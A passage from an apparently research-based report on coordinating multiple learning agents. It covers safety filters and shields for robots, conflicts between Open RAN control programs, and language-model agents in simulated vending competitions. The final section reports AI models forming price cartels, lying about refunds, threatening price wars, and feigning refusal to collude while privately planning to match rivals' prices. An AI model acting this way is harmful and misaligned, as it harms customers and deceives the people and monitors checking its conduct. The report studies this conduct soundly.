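Contracts rule out some joint behaviour that a central shield allows. With the empty cell, separate permissions cannot allow both "A enters and B waits" and "A waits and B enters" without also allowing both robots to enter. A contract, like a convention, can therefore only settle who waits. But the learning program can try several accepted contracts without risking a collision and keep the one that gives the team the highest reward.

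The researchers tested contracts in six simulated tasks, mostly with two learning agents. In three of them, no set of independent local shields could enforce the rule. One was a warehouse task in which an empty robot must not stay in front of a robot carrying a requested shelf. Whether the empty robot is still in the way after a step depends on both robots' moves, so neither robot's shield can enforce the rule alone. A search through 1,369 possible contracts for this task found 16 that worked. In the tasks where independent shields did exist, the team earned more reward with contracts than with those shields, and nearly as much as with a central shield.

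These are small worlds with a finite number of states, and the software has an exact description of their rules. A drone can be anywhere in a room and moving at any speed, so a finite list of its states would have to be a coarse approximation.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions avoid listing states. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when there is room to spare, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For two robots, h can be the distance between them minus the minimum distance. The filter then requires

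dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The robots may approach each other, but the closer they are to the limit, the more slowly they have to do it.

Suppose two robots are 3 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart, so the spare distance h is 2 m. If α is 0.5 per second, their combined closing speed can be at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s. At 2 m apart, the limit falls to 0.5 m/s, and at 1 m apart it is zero. If the robots always close at the limit, the spare distance after t seconds is 2e^(−0.5t) metres, which never reaches zero.

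A central filter takes the velocities that the policies propose and finds the closest set that satisfies this condition for every pair. If both robots propose 1 m/s towards each other, it reduces each to 0.5 m/s. The calculation covers 3 pairs for three robots and 190 for 20. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), it took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for 20, which is a third of the 50 milliseconds between decisions. These times exclude the time needed to collect every robot's position and proposed velocity.

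For robots that control their acceleration instead of their speed, designers apply the condition twice. They define ψ = dh/dt + α₁h and require dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, so the robot starts braking before it reaches the speed limit.

### Sharing responsibility

Each robot can run its own filter, which avoids the central calculation. The simplest design treats the other robot as stationary. In the example, each filter then allows its robot to approach at 1 m/s, so the two robots can close at 2 m/s, twice the limit, even though both filters are working as designed.

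Robots that could change speed instantly would not get too close, because both would slow down as the gap shrank. Real robots need time to brake. If each can slow down by only 0.4 m/s every second, it needs 1.25 m to stop from 1 m/s. Even if both braked at once, they would end up 0.5 m apart, half the minimum distance. A robot approaching a stationary one at the same speed would have stopped with 0.75 m to spare beyond the minimum distance, so a test with only one moving robot would not reveal the fault.

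The repair is to give each robot half of the limit. If v_A and v_B are the speeds at which A and B move towards each other, the condition for the pair is αh − v_A − v_B ≥ 0, and

αh − v_A − v_B = (½αh − v_A) + (½αh − v_B).

If each robot keeps its own bracketed term at or above zero, the sum cannot be negative. Each may therefore approach at 0.5 m/s, for a total of 1 m/s. With the same brakes, each needs only about 0.3 m to stop. Each robot needs only its own velocity and the other's position, so neither has to send a message.

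Equal shares can slow robots more than necessary. If B is parked, a central filter would let A approach at 1 m/s, but A's own filter still holds it to 0.5 m/s. A's filter applies the same limit even when A follows B at a constant distance. Gadipudi and colleagues avoid this second problem during training by measuring each robot's speed relative to the pair's average. The shares can be unequal, for example to let a heavily loaded robot keep its speed, as long as they total no more than the whole limit and both robots use the same division.

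### Learned barrier functions and waypoints

Choosing a good h is hard when there are many robots, obstacles and limits on acceleration, so some researchers train a neural network to calculate it. In graph versions, each robot is a point linked to its neighbours, and all the robots use the same neural network to process those links. This neural network can handle any number of neighbours, so developers can train it with a few robots and deploy it with many. But a learned h can be wrong in situations that were rare in training, and Guo and colleagues point out that these methods generally lack formal guarantees.

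Guo and colleagues use learning only for planning. Every few steps, a learned policy gives each robot a waypoint, and a controller with a fixed safety rule moves the robot towards it. In simulation, policies trained with three robots and three obstacles kept what they call almost perfect safety rates with up to 21 robots or obstacles. Ahmad and colleagues let a learned policy choose among skills, such as manoeuvres on a road, and use barrier functions to carry them out. They report success and safety rates of at least 95% in simulated traffic on conflicting roads. Both methods come with a proof of safety at every moment, so rates below 100% suggest that some assumption of the proof does not always hold in the simulator, though the runs may have failed for other reasons.

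### Training a policy to work without its filter

Gadipudi and colleagues used a central filter to prevent collisions while robots were training, then removed it. Running without the filter would save computation and communication, but the robots collided in 98% of test runs when they had been trained with soft actor-critic, an ordinary learning method that Frick also used for simulated sellers.

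The filter had made it hard for the policy to learn to avoid collisions. If a robot proposed to drive into another one, the filter replaced the action and the robot received the reward for the safe action, so a dangerous proposal earned the same reward as a safe one. The training data also contained hardly any near-collisions.

The method changes training in two ways. First, the policy learns from the actions that the robots carried out and ignores the ones that the filter replaced. Second, in a step called distillation, the policy learns to imitate the filter's output in made-up states where robots are about to hit something. The table shows simulated results without a filter, for policies trained with three robots.

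| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

"Collisions" is the share of runs with at least one collision, and "goals" is the share of robots that reached their destination. The three-robot test had four obstacles and the 16-robot test had two. In both tests, the robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side.

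Distillation is the main factor in preventing collisions. Giving it more weight makes the robots safer in larger groups, but they reach fewer of their goals. At a tenth of the highest weight tested, three robots reached 97.9% of their goals, but 16 robots collided in 36% of runs. At the highest weight, the figures were 93.3% and 1.3%. Three robots never collided at any of these weights, so testing only with that number, which was the number used in training, would not have revealed the difference in safety.

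Across all the standard tests, policies that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 runs. Of these runs, 600 had one robot and 1,200 had three. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero collisions in 1,200 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.25%. The three-robot policies also had no collisions in larger groups of up to eight robots. With 20 robots and random starting points, 3.3% of runs had a collision.

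The policies were also tested on small quadrotor drones, in 16 flights with three drones and two with five. In 17 of the 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones converged in a narrow opening between obstacles until they touched. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the fault lay in the policy. The flights ran at half the simulated speed, relative to the size of the arena. A ground computer calculated the commands using motion-capture cameras, so the tests did not show that the drones can avoid collisions using their own sensors.

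Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small errors do not build up for robots that control their speed directly. If two robots never approach each other more than ν faster than the limit allows, h never falls below −ν/α. In the example, an excess of 0.05 m/s could bring the robots at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 m inside the minimum distance, however long they drove. The proof is weaker for robots that control their acceleration, as the drones did. In one simulated approach at an angle, the error from acting only every 0.05 seconds used up nearly all of the 0.1 m safety margin.

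A filter guarantees safety whatever the policy proposes, but a distilled policy's safety depends on how well it has learned to imitate the filter. So developers would need to check the policy again after every update.

### Deadlock

A filter can prevent every collision by making the robots stand still. In the example, two robots that both want to drive straight ahead slow down as they approach each other and stay about 1 m apart. Each filter chooses the safe action closest to "forward", which is a slower "forward", so neither robot turns aside. The result is the same as in a robotaxi standoff, but here the safety filters cause it. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock among the open problems for barrier-function filters.

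Gadipudi and colleagues reduce the risk by changing the behaviour that their policy imitates. When an obstacle or another robot is in the way, their reference controller adds a sideways movement that always has the same orientation, so two robots that meet head-on each steer to their left and pass. This convention would fail with a robot designed to steer right.

Guo and colleagues leave deadlock to the learned planner, which can send a robot to a waypoint to one side. Adalat and colleagues instead make deadlock a violation of the safety rule. In their railway task, two trains meet on a single track, and the shield must never let them reach a position from which they cannot continue. Their search found 337 contracts that guaranteed this. The method works because the software can examine every position on a small grid, but there is no equally simple test for robots moving freely in a crowded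 room.

### Over-caution and impossible demands

Robots can also fail to reach most of their goals without a complete deadlock. Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, an earlier method that penalises a policy for approaching the filter's limits. With three robots and four obstacles, robots trained with CBF-RL reached at most 13% of their goals, even with the filter on. Every route passed close to an obstacle or another robot, so the penalty discouraged all of them.

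Designers often choose a small safe region because they can prove it is safe. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, propose a less restrictive approach for single robots. They train a backup policy that quickly brings the robot to a state known to be safe. The main policy may then take any action, as long as the backup policy could still rescue the robot afterwards. Their method kept the robot safe in all their tests, including one of acrobatic quadrotor flight, and outperformed the alternatives. With several robots, each backup manoeuvre would also have to be safe in combination with the other robots' manoeuvres.

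Sometimes no action satisfies all the limits. For example, a robot may already be moving towards an obstacle too fast to brake in time. Gadipudi and colleagues let their filter break a limit in such cases, but penalise this heavily. The filter then chooses the least bad action, but it no longer guarantees safety. It is better to keep robots out of such states by making them slow down earlier.

### Inaccurate models

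A filter has to predict what an action will do. Suppose it expects a robot travelling at 1 m/s to brake at 1 m/s² and stop within 0.5 m. On a wet floor, the robot might brake only half as hard and need 1 m. A safety proof that assumes the stronger braking would still be correct, but it would not apply to the robot on the wet floor. Yun and colleagues, for example, prove safety for a robot whose movements follow known equations without any random disturbance.

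Extra distance can absorb some of the error. For the drone flights, Gadipudi and colleagues built obstacles with a radius of 16 cm but gave the policy a radius of 30 cm, to allow for the drone's size and inaccurate movement. In four of the 18 flights, a drone entered this buffer, but no propeller came within 3 cm of an obstacle. A larger buffer would have been safer but would have closed some of the gaps the drones flew through.

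### Late messages

If robots learn each other's positions by radio, the positions are slightly out of date. In the example, suppose the robots are closing at 1 m/s and the latest position is half a second old. The filters use a distance of 3 m when the real distance is 2.5 m, so they allow a combined closing speed of 1 m/s when the limit has already fallen to 0.75 m/s.

A cautious filter would subtract the furthest that both robots could have moved during the delay. If each has a top speed of 1 m/s, they could together move 1 m in half a second. Subtracting this reduces the spare distance from 2 m to 1 m and halves the total closing speed from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s.

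The Erith robots passed each other at 8 m/s with less than 10 mm between them, according to Ingenia. At that speed, the tenth of a second between messages amounts to 80 cm of travel, so the robots could not have relied on radioed positions to dodge each other. A clearance system tolerates delay better because a robot can wait if its clearance arrives late.

Robots with contract-based shields don't need to exchange messages while they work, provided that each robot can work out its permitted actions from what it observes. But all the robots must use the same contract. For the empty cell, one contract might let A enter while B waits, and another might let B enter while A waits. If A used the first and B missed the message to switch from the second, both could enter. Adalat and colleagues change contracts only between runs, when the system resets. A warehouse that operates around the clock would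 need to pause its robots to do this.

### One robot without the filter

Equal shares protect the robots only if both robots keep to them. Suppose B has no filter and drives towards A at 1.5 m/s. A's filter slows A down and stops it when they are 1 m apart, but the filter does not make A retreat, so B drives into A.

A filter that measures B's velocity and makes A keep to the whole limit by itself would do better. It would make A back away at 0.5 m/s when the robots are 3 m apart, and at 1.5 m/s, the same speed as B, when they are 1 m apart. This works only if A can reverse that fast and has free space behind it. Robots that work near people need this kind of filter, because people can't be relied on to do their half of the avoiding, but it will make the robots slower.

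The design of Guo and colleagues similarly depends on both robots braking. Its safety margin includes a braking distance of v²/2a, where v is the closing speed and a is the combined deceleration of the two robots. If they close at 2 m/s and each can brake at 1 m/s², the braking distance is 1 m. If one fails to brake, the distance doubles to 2 m, and the other must end up driving backwards.

Filters from different suppliers can also be incompatible. Suppose A's designers set α to 0.5 per second and B's set it to 1, and each robot takes half of its own limit. At 3 m apart, A may approach at 0.5 m/s and B at 1 m/s. Their combined closing speed of 1.5 m/s exceeds the 1 m/s limit that A's designers relied on, even though both filters work and follow the half-share rule. A single fleet owner can install the same settings on every robot, but in a warehouse with robots from several suppliers, the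 suppliers would need to agree on α, the minimum distance and the braking assumptions.

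## Competing control programs in mobile phone networks

A mobile phone operator owns its whole network, but the programs that steer traffic, adjust antennas and save power can come from different companies that never tested them together. Developers train many of these programs by reinforcement learning, each on its own reward. The programs all act on the same base stations, so one can undo another's changes even when both work as designed.

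### xApps and rApps

The radio access network, or RAN, is the part of a phone network that connects phones by radio. Operators have traditionally bought the base stations for an area and the software that runs them from one manufacturer. Open RAN is a set of standards that splits this system into parts with published interfaces, so operators can combine products from different vendors. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body, writes the specifications.

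The control programs run on two platforms, which ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) distinguishes by speed. Programs on the slower platform, called rApps, work in cycles of a second or more. Programs on the faster one, called xApps, work in cycles of roughly 10 milliseconds to a second. The base stations make even faster decisions, such as which phone gets the next time slot. Each rApp or xApp monitors some measures of performance, such as dropped calls, and sets some parameters, such as transmit power.

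Open RAN engineers use "conflict" for any harmful interference between programs, even between programs with compatible goals. The term therefore includes much of what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In a direct conflict, two programs request different values for the same setting. A coverage program might request 40 watts of transmit power for a cell while an energy saver requests 20. *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), from O-RAN SC, a group that writes open-source software for these networks, describes one control program, or xApp, moving a phone to another cell because of heavy traffic and a second moving it back because too many such moves are failing. A controller can detect a direct conflict before acting because both requests concern the same setting.

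In an indirect conflict, the programs change different parameters that affect the same thing. In the O-RAN ALLIANCE's example, which Wadud (2024) cites, one program tilts an antenna and another changes the offset used to compare the signals from two cells. Both changes move the handover boundary, where a phone switches from one cell to the next. To detect the conflict, a controller needs information about what each parameter does.

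In an implicit conflict, a change harms a measure that nobody had linked to it. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) gives the example of an energy saver and a load balancer that interact through the traffic load. When the energy saver switches a cell off, it changes none of the load balancer's settings, but the cell's users crowd into neighbouring cells, whose traffic the load balancer is trying to even out.

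Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on what engineers already know. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) calls a conflict implicit if the observed effect is missing from its list of known links, so the same conflict would count as indirect once someone had added the link. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* says the official definitions are unclear. According to Wadud, some researchers have labelled indirect conflicts as implicit, which undermines their detection methods.

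### An energy saver and a load balancer in a loop

Suppose A and C are neighbouring cells, and B is a small cell inside A's area that only nearby phones can use. The energy saver switches B off when B's load is below 25%, and on again when the average load of A and C exceeds 65%. When the loads of A and C differ by more than 20 percentage points, the load balancer moves phones at the edge of the busier cell to the other one. These phones are closer to A than to C. They take up 10% of A's capacity when A serves them and 25% of C's when C does, because carrying the same data over a weaker signal takes more capacity.

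The total demand from users never changes in this table.

| Step | Load of A | Load of B | Load of C | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 45% | Energy saver switches B off; its users move to A |
| 2 | 75% | Off | 45% | Load balancer moves edge phones from A to C |
| 3 | 65% | Off | 70% | Energy saver switches B on; its users return |
| 4 | 45% | 20% | 70% | Load balancer moves the edge phones back to A |
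| 5 | 55% | 20% | 45% | Same as step 1 |

Without the load balancer, the network would stay at step 2, where the average load of A and C is only 60%. It would stay at step 1 without the energy saver, so a vendor that tested either program alone would see nothing wrong. When both run, they keep switching B on and off and passing phones back and forth, and save less energy than the operator expected.

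Slowing one program down does not necessarily stop the loop. According to ETSI's document, a stable system needs a much longer cycle for a given task on the slower platform than in the controllers below it. But if the energy saver were a slow rApp, the loop would take longer and still repeat, because the load balancer settles at steps 1 and 3, and both states trigger the energy saver. Raising the energy saver's upper limit from 65% to 70% would break the loop but leave A and C fuller.

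### Profiling before installation

O-RAN specifications require vendors to train and validate learning programs offline before deployment. Cinemre (2025) points out that programs that pass validation can still conflict when network conditions change.

PACIFISTA, one of the detection methods reviewed in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), adds a check by the operator. It works roughly as follows:

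1. The operator runs each program in a test network and records the settings it chooses and the resulting performance.
2. Software maps each program to the parameters it sets, and each parameter to the performance measures it affects. Two programs that share a parameter may conflict directly, and two that share only a measure may conflict indirectly.
3. The software compares the recorded distributions to estimate how severe the conflict would be.

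Suppose an energy-saving program chooses low power 90% of the time, a speed-optimising program chooses it 20% of the time, and both choose high power otherwise. The total variation distance between their choices is 0.7. CURB applies the same measure to sellers' prices. The operator could avoid running two programs together if their distance is above some limit.

In tests of PACIFISTA on Colosseum, a testbed that emulates radio conditions, even programs with similar goals reduced users' throughput (the rate at which data gets through) by 16%. Programs with opposing goals degraded performance by up to 30%.

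Profiling programs separately has the same weakness as other single-agent tests. In the three-cell example, a load balancer tested under the conditions of step 1 would do nothing, so its profile would be empty. The map could still show that both programs affect the cells' loads, but the operator would have to run them together to see the loop. An operator can do this more easily than a city with several robotaxi companies, because it can get a copy of every program it installs. It would still have to repeat the tests after each update.

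### Detection in operation

Conflicts that were missed in the test network can appear in a live one. The detector in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* combines time-stamped records from the network with a catalogue of which programs set each parameter, which measures each parameter affects, and which program is responsible for each measure. Suppose a load balancer changes an offset and failed handovers then rise. The catalogue shows that the offset affects handovers and that another program is responsible for them, so the detector reports an indirect conflict.

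Such a detector can mistake coincidence for cause, for example when handovers fail because a football match has just ended. It also depends on its catalogue, and *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2025) criticises existing methods for assuming that all conflicts are known in advance. It instead uses a graph neural network to reconstruct hidden links from data. GRAPHICA, a related method, also predicts which program is the root cause. But conflicts are rare compared with normal operation, so such methods have few examples to learn from. There may also be no single root cause, as in the three-cell loop, where blaming one program would be arbitrary.

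An operator should not intervene in every conflict it detects. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) separates conflicts that usually resolve themselves from those that keep causing damage. It compares the loss expected without intervention with the loss that would remain after it, plus any harm the intervention itself causes. If a conflict would block ten calls, and an intervention would reduce this to four but disrupt five others, the net gain is only one call. If the conflict would block only three calls, the same intervention would disrupt more calls than it could save, so the operator should leave the conflict alone.

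### Priority rules and a learned arbiter

The simplest remedy is a priority rule, which lets one program's request through and rejects the other. *xApp Distillation* describes the O-RAN ALLIANCE's current schemes as priority rules that either ignore some xApps or roll back their actions.

*ACCoRD* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2026) compared priority rules with an arbiter trained by reinforcement learning. The simulated network had eight base stations and two control programs, called xApps, in indirect conflict. One xApp managed handovers by setting how much stronger another cell's signal must be, and for how long, before a phone switches to it. The other balanced load by setting an offset that makes phones more or less likely to connect to a cell.

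The arbiter can accept a conflicting request, raise or lower the requested value by one step, or reject the request and block the program for ten seconds. Its reward depends on whether phones bouncing between cells, lost connections and blocked calls then become more or less frequent. The arbiter trained for 10,000 simulated seconds, and the researchers then tested each method with 36 random placements of phones. The table shows the average penalty, in which a lost connection or blocked call counts eight times as much as a bounce.

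| Method | 57 phones | 76 phones | 100 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 303 | 424 | 583 |
| Load balancer has priority | 330 | 449 | 603 |
| Handover program has priority | 292 | 413 | 569 |
| Learned arbiter | 298 | 403 | 550 |

A priority rule can do more harm than the conflict it resolves. Giving the load balancer priority was 3% to 9% worse than not intervening. The opposite priority order outperformed the arbiter when there were few phones. The arbiter did best under heavier loads, but with 100 phones its penalty was only 3% lower than the better rule's and 6% lower than with no intervention.

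Adamczyk and Kliks also examined the policy that the arbiter had learned in one of its most successful runs. The arbiter had mostly learned to stop the programs from acting, and in nearly 64% of conflicts it rejected every request. It rejected all conflicting requests from the load balancer, and either rejected the handover program's requests or raised their values by a step, which makes phones slower to switch.

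This may be sensible in an unstable network, but the operator might then not need the load balancer at all, and the comparison did not include a network without it. The reward counted only disruptions, so the arbiter was not directly penalised for blocking a change that would have increased data speeds. Adamczyk and Kliks suggest that operators could make the arbiter less conservative by changing the reward weights. If an untrained arbiter learned in a live network, its early mistakes would affect customers.

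### Compromise settings

If each program scores the possible settings, an arbiter can use the scores to look for a compromise. Suppose the energy saver scores transmit powers of 20, 30 and 40 watts at 10, 6 and 1, and the coverage program scores them at 1, 6 and 8. Under a standard rule from bargaining theory, the arbiter picks the setting with the highest product of scores. The products are 10, 36 and 8, so the cell transmits at 30 watts.

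This rule suits programs from different vendors because their scores don't have to use the same scale. If one vendor multiplied all its scores by ten, the choice would stay the same. But a vendor could distort the result by exaggerating its program's preferences. If the coverage program reported scores of 0, 1 and 8, the products would be 0, 6 and 8, and it would get its 40 watts.

Programs do not normally report such scores. QACM, which resolves conflicts by considering each program's service targets, needs information that O-RAN's standard interfaces do not provide. Adamczyk and Kliks consider QACM impractical for networks with many vendors. Another method, COMIX, needs less information from the programs because it uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. But the simulation takes time, and the accuracy of its results depends on how closely the copy matches the real network.

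### Training the programs as a team

Both kinds of arbiter act after the programs have made incompatible requests. In *Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)*, Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci (2022) instead trained two xApps to take each other's plans into account. One xApp sets the transmit power for each block of radio capacity, and the other assigns the blocks to users. If they act independently, the first may raise a block's power just as the second assigns it to a user with little data waiting. The extra power then hardly increases the amount of data sent, and it interferes with neighbouring cells.

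In team learning, the programs exchange plans before each action:

1. The power program proposes a power level for each block, based on the state of the network.
2. The assignment program sees this proposal and chooses a user for each block.
3. The power program sees the planned assignments and sets the final power levels, using a second neural network.

Both programs learn by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table in ordinary Q-learning, and both are rewarded for throughput. In a simulation with four base stations and 30 users, the researchers compared them with independent learners that did not exchange plans.

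When each user generated 4 megabits of data per second, the team's throughput was 4.6% higher. At 6 megabits, it was 8% or 8.8% higher (the paper gives both figures), and the team lost 64.8% fewer data packets. The benefit grew with the load, as one would expect, because a badly assigned block matters little when there is spare capacity.

These gains are larger than the arbiter's, but the experiments measured different things, and team learning was tested on an easier problem. Both programs had the same goal, higher throughput, so they only had to coordinate. An energy saver and a speed optimiser would still conflict after exchanging plans, and the operator would have to decide how much speed to give up for each unit of energy saved.

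### What vendors have to share

Zhang and colleagues argue that joint training with shared parameters does not suit Open RAN, because vendors use different software and learning settings. Team learning gives the programs more independence, but it still requires a common format for the plans and a place to train the programs together. A program that has learned to interpret its partner's plans may also do worse when the partner changes, as the re-matched sellers did. If one vendor updates its program, another could therefore have to retrain its own.

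Centralised training with a shared critic would require access to every program's observations and actions. Distillation combines several programs into a single agent, which avoids conflicts between them. But Adamczyk and Kliks object that this takes a lot of work and means an operator can no longer simply add a program. It also makes it harder to tell which vendor is responsible for a fault.

Some methods do not require disclosure. In *XAI4C*, Varshney, Puligheddu and colleagues (2025) detect conflicts from each program's inputs and outputs by estimating how much each input contributed to a decision. They report detection up to 30% more accurate than PACIFISTA's, with 41% fewer samples. Cinemre's scheduler coordinates programs that their vendors have already trained, without joint training or retraining. The learned arbiter also needs only the programs' requests and network data.

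Every vendor wants to sell to the network operator, which gives it an advantage that most buyers of a single robotaxi or pricing program lack. As a condition of purchase, the operator could require each vendor to provide a test copy of its program and notice of each update, while letting the vendor keep its source code secret. The operator could then test the programs together in its own test network, though vendors might still refuse to let their programs train on a competitor's outputs.

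### Specifications and deployment in 2026

Standards for resolving conflicts are still at an early stage. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023) noted that most popular Open RAN designs had no standard system for doing so. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has since published a technical report on conflicts between xApps, which *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* lists as a first version. The report covers only conflicts over the interface between the xApp platform and the base stations.

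O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (July 2026) lists a first report on conflicts involving rApps and a second version of a study on conflicts between the policies that the slower platform sends to the faster one. These documents analyse the problems and recommend solutions, but reports and studies do not bind vendors to a particular method.

The architecture specification's one firm safeguard is that base stations must be able to keep providing service if the xApp platform fails, although they may lose some of its optimisation. An operator that cannot resolve a conflict should therefore be able to switch off the xApps involved without taking down the network.

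Operators are now buying the platforms on which these programs run. A market research firm writing in RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026) expects spending on these platforms and their applications to grow by 40% a year through 2030. RCR Wireless News' *VodafoneThree puts P.I. Works' SMO at the center of network transformation* (2026) reports that the British operator is putting a platform from the supplier P.I. Works at the centre of its network overhaul. Purchases and forecasts don't show how many learning programs from different vendors control the same cells, or how often they clash.

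Operators may end up using a narrower mix of vendors than Open RAN's founders hoped. Blackman (2026), in *Tuesday (telco diary)*, describes a shift away from the promise of supplier diversity towards standard interfaces, as operators weigh the cost and complexity of combining products. An operator that bought all its control programs from one vendor could ask that vendor to train and test them together. This would reduce conflicts between programs developed separately, but the operator would have less of the choice that Open RAN was meant to provide.

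## Language-model agents running rival shops

Unlike a phone network, rival shops have no single operator, and language-model agents running them can also write to each other. In 2026 simulations, such agents proposed price cartels in plain English, sometimes within the first few rounds.

A language-model agent is a text-generating model with tools, such as email, and an instruction to do a job. Its developers train the model beforehand, partly by reinforcement learning, and it does not change during the game. The agent adapts only through its notes and its record of events. The simulated Q-learning sellers needed about a million rounds to reach high prices, and mostly lost those prices when researchers paired them with sellers they had not trained with. Language-model agents can collude with unfamiliar agents from the start, probably because their training text includes a great deal about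 how cartels work.

### Vending machines on the same street

The longest series of tests comes from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI models behave when they run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The model must pay $2 a day for the location and is eliminated if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

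In Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run their own vending machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each is scored individually. In the solo version, the instructions state that only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts. The customers, suppliers and money are simulated, so no real person loses money if the models in the Arena form a cartel.

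Undercutting can be profitable there because customers almost always pick the cheapest option. Suppose three machines sell 30 drinks a day between them, and each drink costs $1.50 wholesale. If all three charge $2.15, each sells ten and makes a daily profit of $6.50. A machine that drops its price to $2.14 can sell all 30 and make $19.20 a day, until the others cut their prices too. An agreement to hold prices is therefore profitable only if the agents can rely on each other to keep it or can punish one that breaks it.

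### Cartels from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Anthropic's early Claude models tended to refuse to collude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. That changed in 2026 with the next models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), they formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

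Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, still fixed prices, but less often. In one game it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules did not forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price, pointing out that it and its ally had larger reserves. This explicit agreement and threat are closer to a textbook cartel than anything found in the audit of the Q-learners.

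When Opus 4.8 did refuse to collude, it seemed to be trying to avoid a penalty. It skipped one agreement because price-fixing was "risky and probably against the rules".

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so these runs alone are weak evidence of a difference. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of them concerned coordination.

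Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than on how much harm it does.

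### A price floor and a complaint

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 took part in the July games. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). They knew the others were AI models but not which models they were, according to Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026).

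Сизов describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other agents to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it because it thought Sol had competed rather than cheated. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or disqualification. Management answered every message by saying it might or might not act, and it never acted.

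Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to Andon Labs' leaderboard, its record average of $11,182 comes from running a machine alone, not from a year of competitive operation, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports. The figure therefore does not show that cartels were profitable.

### Models that refused

Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three models in the Arena. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

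These games show that a model can do well without a cartel, but there was no cartel to compete against, so they don't show that refusing to collude is the better strategy. GPT-6 Sol had also earned the most of the three when each ran a machine alone. The June games are more relevant because GPT-5.5 was the only model that refused to collude, and it finished ahead of Fable 5, which came last. A seller that stays out of a cartel can profit from it by charging slightly less than its members. But Fable 5 had also performed poorly on its own, so cartels may have had little to do with its last place.

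GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels in an earlier test against Opus 4.7, so it does not always refuse them. A model's behaviour can depend on which agents it meets and what they propose.

A written refusal can also be misleading. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case where Fable 5 told a rival it would not enter any price agreement while privately planning to match competitors' prices. A test that searches emails for agreements would count this as a refusal, even though customers would pay the same as under an agreement.

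Andon Labs has since begun a test with real businesses, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models devise their own businesses and compete for profit. The early shops include a translation service and one selling same-day funeral programmes, which had lost $503 after two sales. Shops that sell such different things have little opportunity to fix prices with each other.

### Anthropic's pricing game

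Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) used a simpler market to study whether agents need to talk to each other to collude. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Each agent was told to maximise its own profit. They all had the same wholesale price, so competition should push the selling price down to about that level.

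When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that they all paid 10 wholesale and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic saw this collusion in groups of this size, although adding sellers had weakened collusion among the Q-learners.

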